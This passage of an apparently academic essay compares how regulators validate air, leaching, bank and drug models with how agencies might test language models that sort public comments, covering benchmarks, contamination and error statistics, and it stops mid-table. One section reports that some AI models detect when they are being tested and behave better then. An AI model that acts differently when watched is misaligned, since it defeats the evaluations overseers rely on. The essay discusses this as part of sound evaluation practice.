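EPA struggled longer with a laboratory test that predicts whether a waste will contaminate groundwater. A technician grinds up a sample, mixes it with an acidic fluid and measures the toxic substances in the liquid. EPA set the limits at 100 times the drinking-water standards because it assumed the liquid would become 100 times weaker before it reached a well. The limit for arsenic was 5 milligrams per litre (mg/l).

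McGarity and Wagner treat this test as a simple predictive model. The beaker represents a municipal landfill above groundwater, where rotting household rubbish produces acid. EPA chose that landfill as a plausible worst case for mismanaged waste.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Edison Electric Institute v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1993), mining and electricity companies argued that their mineral wastes were very unlikely to end up in a municipal landfill. At least four of these wastes came in average volumes of more than 8,000 tons a year per facility, while two-thirds of municipal landfills took in less than that in total. The test assumed a drinking well 500 feet away, but the companies said most of their sites were in remote parts of the West. EPA had written that mineral wastes were unlikely to meet the acids that decaying rubbish produces.

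The court let EPA use one worst-case landfill for every kind of waste. EPA had to show only that it was plausible that companies sent mineral waste to municipal landfills, not that they commonly did. But EPA had no evidence that this was plausible, so the court sent the matter back.

By the time the dispute returned to the D.C. Circuit in *Association of Battery Recyclers* (2000), EPA had collected reports of mineral waste in municipal landfills. The reports were thin, and some relied on eyewitnesses who could not document what the waste contained or who had handled it, but the court accepted them. It rejected the use of the test on waste from old manufactured-gas plants. Nobody had produced such waste for more than 40 years, so it would reach a landfill only if someone dug it up during a clean-up. EPA had no concrete evidence that anyone was sending it there. One judge dissented from this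 part of the decision.

These companies complained that the test overstated the danger of their waste. In the D.C. Circuit's *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), the same test had understated the danger of another waste, the used carbon linings of aluminium smelting pots. The linings absorb chemicals for several years and then crack, and the old ones contain cyanide, arsenic and fluoride. EPA banned companies from dumping them on land without treatment, and used the leaching test to check whether treatment had stopped the arsenic and fluoride from leaching out.

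Reynolds Metals, which treated nearly all of this waste, heated it in a kiln with limestone and sand and buried the residue in a landfill that took nothing else. The residue was highly alkaline, and there was no household rubbish to counteract the alkalinity. Arsenic and fluoride dissolve most easily in alkaline conditions. The residue passed the test, but the liquid draining from the landfill contained 2,228 mg/l of fluoride, about 46 times the limit of 48 mg/l, and 6.55 mg/l of arsenic, against a limit of 5 mg/l.

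EPA admitted that the test was "not a good model" for this waste but kept requiring it. The judges could not make sense of that and struck down the treatment standard. They also struck down the dumping ban, because they concluded that Congress had meant the two to work together. However, they offered EPA time to write a temporary replacement.

Agencies often defend a crude model by arguing that it errs on the side of caution. *Columbia Falls* is a good reason to ask whether that remains true when the model is used for something else, since a test that was harsh for one waste turned out to be mild for another. An agency that tells a language model to flag every doubtful comment could have the same problem. The model might flag far too many typed letters and still miss most of the objections in scanned ones.

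### A power station beside a lake

A model can also fall outside its niche because of where it is used. In the 1980s case *Ohio v. EPA* (not the 2024 ozone decision of the same name), EPA had used a plume model called CRSTER to predict pollution from two power plants on the shore of Lake Erie. Based on the results, it allowed their emissions to rise by 400 per cent.

Shorelines are difficult for simple plume models. On a sunny day the air over a cool lake is calm and stable, so a plume can drift without spreading much. When the plume moves over warm land, rising air churns it and can bring concentrated pollution down to the ground. A formula that assumes the same conditions along the plume's whole path will miss this.

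A federal appeals court ruled that EPA had acted arbitrarily because it had not evaluated or tested its model at the site in question. In a later opinion, the judges said they were not requiring agencies to validate every model at every site. McGarity and Wagner call the case "arguably aberrational", and challengers have lost similar cases when they offered no concrete evidence that a location was unusual. The Forest Service won one such case because it had supplemented its general model with other tools and studies.

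The Ohio ruling seems more reasonable than its reputation suggests. EPA was using the model to allow a very large increase at two known places, not to make a quick estimate for hundreds of unknown ones, and it could have compared the model with measurements at those two places before deciding.

### How EPA approves an air model

For air pollution, EPA already had a procedure for deciding which model suits which problem. In 1977 Congress told the agency to specify models for particular conditions, and the next year EPA published its *Guideline on Air Quality Models*, which is now part of federal regulations. The guideline names preferred models and describes when to use them. For example, AERMOD is the preferred model for most industrial sources at distances up to 50 kilometres. A company that uses AERMOD as the guideline describes doesn't have to prove again that the model is suitable.

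A company that wants to use something else needs approval from EPA's regional office, which consults a central group called the Model Clearinghouse so that different regions make consistent decisions. There are three ways to get approval:

1. The company shows that the alternative gives the same estimates as the preferred model.
2. It compares both models with measured pollution and shows that the alternative performs better for this application.
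3. It shows that no preferred model suits the application.

The third route requires the most supporting evidence. Scientists must have reviewed the alternative model, its theory must fit the problem, and the necessary data must exist. Tests must show that it is not biased towards underestimates, and the company and the regulator must agree in advance on how to use it. Under the guideline, modellers working on tall chimneys at or near a shoreline should consider the effect that caused the trouble in Ohio and agree on a suitable model with the reviewing authority.

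These approvals can be narrow. In 2011 EPA's Seattle office approved a new way of preparing weather data for AERMOD so that companies exploring for oil in the Arctic could use the model at sea, but only over ice-free water. EPA added the method to AERMOD's own weather software in 2024, 13 years later. Language models become obsolete in far less time, so an agency could adopt the principle of approving a model for a particular application but would need a much faster process.

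Matching a model to its intended use also requires knowing which conditions matter. Air modellers can list distance, terrain and open water because they understand how these affect a plume, but nobody has a comparable list for language models.

### What a language model is suitable for

Developers do not design a general-purpose language model for one set of conditions, so an agency can't learn the model's niche from its design. Getting an answer from the model doesn't show that the input falls within that niche either. Parker and colleagues' models handled one letter well but returned email headers from another letter that looked much the same to a person.

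Coglianese's *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* compares language models to taxi drivers who have a confident opinion on everything. In one example, Google's Gemini reported that Indiana had won one American football game and Georgia another before either game had started. Indiana later won its game, but Georgia lost.

Coglianese argues that the evidence an agency needs depends on the kind of task. If an AI tool does the same specific job repeatedly, such as sorting comments, the agency can compare its answers with human decisions or real outcomes and count how often it is right. But an agency may make some policy choices only once. EPA sets essentially one national limit for each pollutant, so it can't count past successes to establish that a language model is good at choosing ozone limits.

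When Coglianese asked about the ozone limit, ChatGPT recommended lowering it from 70 parts per billion to 60. He thinks EPA could not lawfully rely on that answer alone. Officials would still have to review the health evidence, compare the alternatives and explain their choice, much as they do now.

Many policy questions contain repeatable tasks. Before choosing an ozone limit, for example, EPA has to find the relevant health studies and record their results. If a language model extracted the results of 400 studies, staff could reread 50 of them and count the model's mistakes. They could also check whether its search had missed studies that experts already knew about.

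That would still leave the choice of an ozone limit. The Clean Air Act requires a limit that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and no error rate can show how wide a margin is adequate. It would also be hard to tell what had influenced the model's recommendation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when setting these limits, but a lot of the public argument about ozone is about cost, and the model may have learned from it.

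Breaking a question into parts can also create a false sense of security. Someone has to decide what the parts are, and nobody will check a part they leave out. A model might summarise 400 studies perfectly without anyone asking whether those studies included enough children with asthma.

Coglianese's other example is harder to classify. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the second Trump administration, used a language model to identify Veterans Affairs contracts that were not "directly supporting patient care" and treated them as candidates for cancellation. The model apparently selected some contracts for critical safety equipment, and the employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend running it and simply acting on its output.

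Coglianese concludes that the tool could not make nuanced judgements about medical care. But reading contracts and answering the same question about each is a repeatable task, so hospital staff could have classified a few hundred themselves and counted the model's errors. Even a perfect score would not have justified the cancellations, because those depended on whether a hospital could manage without the service, which a contract's wording may not reveal. The mining companies had similarly objected that the leaching test, even if it accurately measured what dissolves in acid, was of little use if their waste was never exposed to acid.

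An agency therefore needs to count how often a language model gives the right answer. It also needs to find out whether the decision really depends on that answer, which the count can't show.

Coglianese also suggests that an agency would almost certainly act arbitrarily if it refused to use an AI tool it had shown to be better than people. That goes further than older cases such as *Small Refiner*, which left EPA free to choose a simple model over a more elaborate one. An agency could have good reasons to stay with human readers, for example if the tool's supplier will not guarantee access to the same version.

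### Bank supervisors leave language models out

American bank supervisors have long tied validation to a model's purpose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk that a bank relies on a wrong or misused model. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

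The new guidance still ties validation to a model's purpose. The agencies advise banks to start by stating clearly what a model is for, and to match the validation to the model's use and importance. They warn that even a sound, accurate model can be risky if someone misapplies it. For instance, a model that predicts mortgage losses well might mislead a bank that used it for credit cards. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider analysing that use separately and reviewing its controls.

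In a footnote, however, the agencies exclude generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions itself. They call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. Supervisors also will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

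Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers a conventional statistical model that a bank uses to estimate whether a borrower will repay, but not a language model that reads the same application and recommends a decision. The borrower may care little which one the bank used. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports ending the old framework, which suited language models badly, but warns that removing it without a replacement is dangerous.

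Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe particular statistical tests for language models, but the advice about purpose should stay. That advice matters more for a model that has no particular purpose until a bank gives it one.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They did not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

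PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had already started asking about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions in September that examiners could use, along with lists of documents and levels of risk. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks.

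On 4 November the OCC itself filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a presidential order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may write down what a system is and is not designed to do, what data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person may need to step in. The bank may also assess each use before it starts and after any important change. The OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by the possible consequences, not by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft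 documents.

This is close to what the April guidance recommends for other models. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and the repeated "may" lets a bank do much less.

### The drug regulator's context of use

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance titled *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It covers AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI that only helps to discover drugs or to make office work more efficient.

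A company starts by stating the question it wants to answer. It then defines the "context of use", which covers the model's exact role in answering that question and any other evidence the company will rely on. The FDA treats credibility as trust in a model's performance in that context, so a company can't establish a model's credibility once for all uses.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Patients in earlier trials had to stay in hospital for 24 hours after taking it, but some had a low risk of the reaction. The company wants to use an AI model to decide which patients can go home after a dose.

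The FDA would judge the risk by how much the model influences the decision and how serious a mistake would be. Here the model's output alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so the company would need strong evidence. It would plan its tests, discuss the plan with the FDA, carry it out, report any departures from it, and decide whether the model was adequate for this use.

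If the model falls short, the company may not have to abandon it. It could collect more data or try a different kind of model. It could also add other evidence, such as a blood test, which would reduce the model's influence on the decision without making the model more accurate.

The FDA's approach is easier to apply to language models than a checklist for statistical equations, because it does not require understanding every calculation inside a model. However, it relies on an honest description of how the model is used. A company could describe its model as one source of evidence among several when, in practice, doctors just follow its advice.

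### Approving the sorting task

An agency could adapt this approach to the 100,000 comments. It would not approve the language model in general. It would approve a particular version with a particular prompt for deciding which comments staff should read, and write down the limits:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this comment contain an objection? | Is the objection right? How should the agency answer it? |
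| Documents | Typed comments in English, up to ten pages | Scanned letters, spreadsheets, longer reports, other languages |
| Subject | Proposed rules on air pollution | Other proposed rules |
| System | The tested version and prompt | Any later version or different prompt |
| Use of the answer | Choosing which comments staff read | Reporting how many people oppose the rule |

The limits in this example come from the comments the agency used in its tests. If these included no scanned letters, the agency has no evidence that the model can handle them, however well it handles everything else. Suppose 4,000 of the 100,000 comments fall outside the limits. At three minutes each, staff can read them all in 200 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a major rule, and the agency avoids having to argue later that a scan is much the same as a typed page.

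The agency can also reduce the model's influence, as the FDA suggests. If staff use the model only to choose which comments to read first, and eventually read them all, they will just read a missed objection later. If they can't read them all, a random sample of the unflagged comments would provide the kind of check against reality that EPA dropped before it lost *Chemical Manufacturers*.

Staff also need permission to depart from the tool. The D.C. Circuit examined EPA's air model more closely because EPA applied it to every chemical regardless of the evidence. If a trade association writes that the agency has overlooked its objection, an official should read the letter instead of replying that the language model did not flag the objection.

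The limit on subject matter may be the hardest to keep. Once the tool has worked well on comments about an air pollution rule, another office will want to use it for a proposal on fishing quotas, which most people will see as the same task. It may be, but with a prompt written for air pollution, the tool might miss an important objection. For example, a boat owner might write a single line saying that the cod have moved north since the last survey, and the tool might classify it as an anecdote. The office could check quickly by testing the tool on a few hundred fisheries comments that people have already read.

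## Testing a model's output against known outcomes

A trial on a few hundred comments can show that a sorting tool works badly, but a good result is weaker evidence than it seems. People who test air, climate and bank models face the same problem, because a model can match past data for the wrong reasons or fail in exactly the cases that matter. Bank supervisors use the term "outcomes analysis" for comparing a model's output with what happened.

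### Air models against monitors

To test an ozone model, modellers run it for a past period and compare its predictions with monitor readings. They often summarise the result as the normalised mean bias (NMB), which shows whether the model is too high or too low overall:

NMB = Σ(P − O) / ΣO × 100%

Here P is a prediction, O is the reading at the same place and time, and Σ means adding up all the pairs. Overestimates can cancel underestimates in this formula, so modellers also calculate the normalised mean error (NME), which ignores the plus and minus signs:

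NME = Σ|P − O| / ΣO × 100%

Modellers normally pool readings from many monitors, but five days from one monitor are enough to show the arithmetic. The figures are in parts of ozone per billion parts of air.

| Day | Observed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| 2 | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| 3 | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| 4 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 5 | 78 | 67 | −11 |
| Total | 300 | 303 | +3 |

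The bias is 3/300, or 1 per cent. Without their signs the differences add up to 33, so the error is 11 per cent.

Since 2017 American modellers have had reference ranges for these statistics, based on 38 earlier studies. About a third of past results met the "goals", and about two-thirds met the looser "criteria".

| | Goal | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone: bias | Within ±5% | Within ±15% |
| Ozone: error | Under 15% | Under 25% |
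| Fine particles: bias | Within ±10% | Within ±30% |
| Fine particles: error | Under 35% | Under 50% |

The model in the example easily meets both goals for ozone. But ozone exceeded 70 parts per billion, the level of the national limit, on two days, and the model predicted no such days. It overpredicted ozone when the air was clean and underpredicted it on the dirty days, which matter most to an agency deciding whether a city needs stricter controls.

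The ranges also show only how a model compares with other models. Most models predict nitrate particles badly, so a nitrate model can meet the criterion with an error above 100 per cent. Such a model may be respectable by the field's standards but useless for a particular decision. EPA suggested numerical ranges for ozone models in 1991 but later stopped recommending any, and now asks modellers to weigh several kinds of evidence.

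EPA also uses the model's predicted percentage change rather than its raw predictions. If a model projects that new controls will reduce ozone by 10 per cent on the worst days, EPA applies that percentage to the monitor readings, so a reading of 76 would fall to 68.4. The method gives the right answer even if the model is always too low by the same proportion, as long as the model responds correctly to lower emissions. Matching past readings is a weak test of that response. When researchers ran two popular American models for the same year, both passed the usual tests, yet they gave rather different results for the same emission cuts.

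### Climate projections against later temperatures

Modellers can adjust a model until it reproduces the past, so a good match with old data may just reflect the adjustments. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing each projection only with temperatures measured after it was published. It covers 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001, most of them followed to 2017. It counts a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends includes zero.

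Ten of the 17 were consistent. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

Some of these errors had little to do with climate physics, because a modeller in 1988 had to guess how much carbon dioxide and other gases people would emit over the following decades. Hausfather and colleagues also compared how much warming each model produced for a given "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by those gases and other influences. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from a forcing of 1.2 watts per square metre, but the forcing turned out to be 0.8 and the warming 0.4°C. The projection was 50 per cent too high, but both the model and the real climate warmed by 0.5°C for each watt per square metre. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

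The second test also showed that some accurate projections were lucky. Several models from the 1970s left out the time the oceans take to warm up, which made the models too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right. Oreskes and colleagues had warned that errors could cancel in this way.

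This record is a strong reason to trust projections of average global temperature. It gives much less reason to trust projections of rainfall in one valley, or the damage functions behind the social cost of carbon. Noisy data also make it easier for a projection to be consistent with observations. Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main count because ten years of temperatures could not show much about whether it was right.

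Climate scientists had to wait decades for this evidence, and by then nearly all the models were obsolete. An agency needs to know much sooner whether a language model sorts comments well, and its staff can start checking this week by reading some of the comments.

### Counting a bank's bad days

Banks find out even sooner whether their models are accurate. Each day, many calculate a loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Back-testing means counting the days when their losses exceed that figure. Over a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three such days.

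The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, turned this count into a traffic-light system in 1996. A bank with up to four bad days is in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where its supervisor may require more capital, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor normally presumes the model is faulty.

A year is a short time for counting rare events. If bad days occur independently, an accurate model has about an 11 per cent chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. If losses exceed a model's limit twice as often as they should, the model still has about a 44 per cent chance of staying in the green zone. The yellow zone is sensible because it lets a supervisor react to weak evidence without treating it as proof.

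The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance recommends outcomes analysis even for models that banks buy from vendors, including those whose code the vendor keeps secret. It also advises banks to keep checking a model's performance after they approve it. The guidance excludes language models, but outcomes analysis would suit them because it requires only the model's answers and the correct ones.

### Benchmarks and labelled samples

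Developers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. An agency can also create a labelled sample by having staff classify some real comments, then compare the model's answers with theirs. A benchmark can help the agency choose a model, but only the labelled sample tests the model on the agency's own task.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published voluntary draft guidance on benchmarks in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a test that fits its purpose, running it, and reporting the results. NIST cautions that automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), NIST published a draft framework in August that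 helps organisations build their own tests instead of relying on generic ones.

*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, builds on the January draft. It singles out the common and serious mistake of adjusting the prompt on the same questions used for the final score. As a starting point, the group suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest unseen until the end.

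Following this advice takes a lot of staff time when the important cases are rare. Only 2 per cent of the comments in the running example contain an objection, so staff would have to read about 5,000 at random to find 100. At three minutes each, that takes 250 hours. If the agency then used three-quarters of the objections to improve the prompt, about 25 would remain for the final test. The group says its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and this agency would do better to keep most of its objections for the final test.

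Staff could find objections faster by searching for words such as "unlawful" or "error", but then the sample would contain mainly the objections that are easiest to spot.

The agency also has to choose the right score, because a tool that flagged nothing would classify 98 per cent of these comments correctly. The useful figures are recall, the share of objections the tool catches, and precision, the share of flagged comments that contain an objection.

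### Test questions in the training data

Test questions can end up in a model's training text, by accident or by design, and a high score then means little. Researchers call this contamination. It resembles adjusting a climate model to match past temperatures, except that an agency often can't tell whether contamination has happened.

One remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that handle images as well as text. A regulator could use the same arrangement for the models it supervises.

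An agency sorting comments has an easier remedy. It can test the tool on newly submitted comments, which the model can't have trained on. If it has to use old comments, it should at least switch off web search during the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes look up benchmark answers online, and the preamble to an old rule could give a model most of the answers.

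### Tests that measure something else

Even an uncontaminated test can fail to measure what its name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The experts assessed each benchmark's construct validity, meaning whether it measured what it was supposed to measure.

About 78 per cent of the articles defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. A benchmark for "harmlessness", for instance, depends on what one considers harmful. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 per cent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity.

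Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is poor evidence of how it would handle larger numbers. A benchmark of legal reasoning could have a similar flaw for an agency's purposes. Most law exam questions state the legal problem clearly, but a farmer who writes that the new buffer strip would take the only dry track to the barn may not mention the law.

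Bean and colleagues' review itself used a small OpenAI language model to help reduce 2,189 articles to 522 before people screened those. They checked the model on 50 articles that people had labelled, and it achieved an F1 score of 84 per cent. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, so a tool can reach 84 per cent with 96 per cent recall and 75 per cent precision, or the reverse. An agency using the first tool to sort comments would waste some staff time on irrelevant ones, while an agency using the second would miss a quarter of the objections.

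### Scores without error bars

Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

Suppose a tool catches 95 of the 100 objections in a random sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 89 to 98 per cent. At those rates, the tool would miss between roughly 40 and 220 of 2,000 objections. If the agency kept only 25 objections for the final test and the tool caught 24, the interval would widen to about 80 to 99 per cent.

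In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) set out statistical methods for estimating this uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, explains that a score can be used to measure how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions or to estimate how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate for the wider population is less certain because the benchmark could have included different questions. When the researchers tested 22 models, some pairs differed clearly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

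An agency nearly always needs the second answer, because it already knows what the comments in its labelled sample contain and wants to know about the others.

An average can also hide how a model fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) compares a system that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. The two can be equally accurate, but people can learn which tasks the first system fails on and do those themselves. The Princeton researchers ran 14 leading models several times on each task and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. An agency can check its own tool with little extra work by running the labelled sample five times.

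The answer key may also be wrong. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in a customer-service benchmark made some models look overconfident when they had solved the task. An agency should have a second person look at every case where the model and the staff disagree, because the model will sometimes be right.

### Models that behave differently in tests

In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

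Language models can behave differently in tests without anyone having programmed them to. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that some of their models could sometimes detect that they were being tested, and tended to behave better when they did. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now lists this among the common problems testers should expect. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer sometimes include a remark that the prompt looks like a test. But a model may pick up signs of a test without mentioning them, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether it has.

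A model's ability to recognise a test is a bigger problem for supervisors than for an agency sorting letters. A supervisor may want to know whether a model will deceive its users or help a criminal, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can do this. There is less obvious reason for a comment-sorting tool to perform better when tested, though its results on an artificial set of tidy, typed comments could still differ from its results on real ones.

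The agency can largely remove the difference between the test and ordinary use by mixing the labelled comments into the ordinary batch and using the same prompt for all of them. Supervisors can ask companies for records of how a model behaved with real users, within the limits of privacy law. Researchers first noticed Volkswagen's excess emissions in a similar way, by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

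### What the sorting tool misses

Suppose the agency has done all this and finds that its tool catches 95 per cent of objections and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other comments. For the 100,000 comments, that gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an objection | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Contains none | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,800 | 93,200 | 100,000 |

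Only 28 per cent of the flagged comments contain an objection, even though both of the tool's headline figures are 95 per cent, because objections are so rare. The wrongly flagged comments mainly take up staff time. Staff can read all 6,800 flagged comments in 340 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to read every comment.

The 100 missed objections are the main concern. They are among 93,200 comments that nobody has read, so the agency can't see them in its results. It can estimate their number by reading a random sample of those comments. A sample of 3,000 would take staff another 150 hours to read, and if the tool had missed 100 objections, they would find about three on average.

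Suppose they find none. The agency might be tempted to announce that the tool missed nothing, but the sample can't support that. If one unflagged comment in 1,000 contained an objection, the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The agency can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no more than about one in 1,000. One in 1,000 of 93,200 is about 93, so even a perfect result is compatible with 93 missed objections.

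Reducing that limit takes a lot of reading. To be 95 per cent confident that the tool missed no more than ten comments, staff would have to read about 24,000 unflagged comments and find none that it should have flagged. To be equally confident that it had missed none, they would have to read 95 per cent of the unflagged comments with the same result, so the tool would save them little reading.

These calculations assume that staff recognise every objection in the sample. If they overlook one in ten, the limit of 93 rises to about 104.

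### An average and a duty to each objection

An agency must answer every significant comment, so a language model's high catch rate does not show that the agency has met its duty. Answering 1,900 other objections does not make up for ignoring one serious flaw in the rule. An air model, by contrast, can be slightly wrong at many monitors and still support a sound decision about a region.

The number of missed comments may exaggerate the problem, however, because many people make the same point and one answer can address them all. If five letters make a point and the tool has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each, the chance that it misses all five is about three in ten million. If only one letter makes the point, the chance is 5 per cent. The tool is therefore most likely to miss objections that only one person raised.

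The model also tends to miss similar comments together. If five boat owners object in the same brief, informal style, it may not recognize any of their comments as objections. The agency should count missed points as well as missed comments. Staff can group the objections in the labelled sample by the point they make, then count the points the model would have missed completely. They should look most closely at the points that could change the rule.

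Before drafting its replies, the agency could also post a list of the points it had found in the letters, so that anyone whose objection was missing could say so. This would add a few weeks to the schedule, but it would direct staff to comments that a random sample is unlikely to find.

### What human readers miss

The agency's best reply to a critic is that people miss objections too. Contractors who spent weeks sorting photocopied comments surely overlooked some objections, and agencies seldom measured how many.

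The closest good evidence comes from medicine, where researchers screen thousands of abstracts to find the studies that belong in a review. Gartlehner and colleagues tested 280 people on this task in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020). When two people screened each abstract, the share missed fell from 13 per cent to 3 per cent. If a single reader missed 13 per cent of the 2,000 objections in the public comments, 260 would go unnoticed, against 100 for the tool. The real figure could be higher or lower, because comments differ from abstracts.

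People also disagree about what they have read. Bean and colleagues had experts review 46 of the benchmark articles twice, and the reviews' agreement scored 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76 per cent of the time. Two officials could likewise disagree about whether a complaint about a dry track to the barn is an objection to the rule. If they did, an answer counted as the tool's error may be a matter of opinion.

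These figures weaken the case for demanding perfection from a language model, but human errors may be less harmful in one respect, because different readers tend to overlook different things and a second reader catches much of what the first missed. A language model applies the same weights to every comment. If it handles one style of writing badly, it may misread every comment written that way among the 100,000, and running it again will help little.

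A fair test would have one group of staff read all the comments without the tool, another group use the tool as planned on the same comments, and a third group settle the disagreements. Evaluators call this kind of comparison an uplift study, because it measures how much AI improves on what people already do. In November 2026, NIST opened for comment a draft on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) to mean AI.

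NIST could use such a study itself. When it asked for comments on its August draft, NIST (2026) said that its staff might use AI to help summarise or analyse them. If an agency can show that its staff find more distinct objections with the tool than without it, critics will have trouble arguing that the agency should go back to the old method. However well the tool scores, the agency can't show this unless it has also measured how well its staff do without it.

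## Sensitivity and uncertainty analysis

An agency that compares its comment-sorting tool's results with its staff's is testing only one prompt. If another official had written the prompt, the tool might have flagged different comments, and the comparison would not reveal this. Modellers investigate such questions by changing a model's inputs and seeing how the output changes. Uncertainty analysis estimates how widely the output could vary, given the uncertainty about the inputs and the model's structure. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input or assumption contributes to that variation, so that people know which ones to measure again or debate.

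### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input and leave the others alone. For the chimney with an estimated concentration of 840 µg/m³, changing each input in the plume formula by 20 per cent has these effects:

| Input | 20% lower | 20% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Emission rate | −20% | +20% |
| Wind speed | +25% | −17% |
| Sideways spread (σy) | +25% | −17% |
| Vertical spread (σz) | −37% | +21% |
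| Effective height | +55% | −42% |

A larger vertical spread brings more of the plume down to the ground but also dilutes it. At 32 metres the first effect is stronger, so the estimate rises as the spread increases. The two effects balance when the spread reaches 50 metres, the same as the effective height, and the estimate peaks there at about 1,100 µg/m³.

An official can use these figures to decide whether to issue a permit. If the legal limit is 1,000, the chimney passes on the best estimate but would fail under several of the changes in the table. The effective height deserves attention first. It includes a guess about how far the hot gas rises after leaving the chimney, and if the true height is 20 per cent lower, the concentration is about 1,300. The vertical spread is a smaller concern, because an error in it alone can't push the estimate above 1,100, however badly the Nebraska curves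 fit the site.

Giving every input the same 20 per cent range is convenient but unrealistic. A company with a monitor in its chimney may know its emissions to within 2 per cent, while its estimate of how those emissions spread could be wrong by 50 per cent.

The method also misses the effect of changing several inputs together. Cutting the effective height by 20 per cent raises the estimate by 55 per cent when the vertical spread is 32 metres, but nearly doubles it when the spread is 25.6 metres. If all five inputs were wrong by 20 per cent in the unfavourable direction, the concentration would be about 2,600 µg/m³, twice the highest figure that any single change produces. That is still well below a limit of 10,000 µg/m³, so an official applying that limit could end the analysis here.

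### Sampling many inputs together

Monte Carlo analysis tests combinations of input values. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, based for example on wind records from a local weather station. A computer draws one value for each input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs above the limit is an estimate of the chance of exceeding it.

A tiny version needs no computer. Suppose only the emission rate and the vertical spread are uncertain, and each is equally likely to be 20 per cent lower than expected, as expected, or 20 per cent higher. That gives nine equally likely concentrations, in µg/m³:

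| | Spread 25.6 m | Spread 32 m | Spread 38.4 m | Average |
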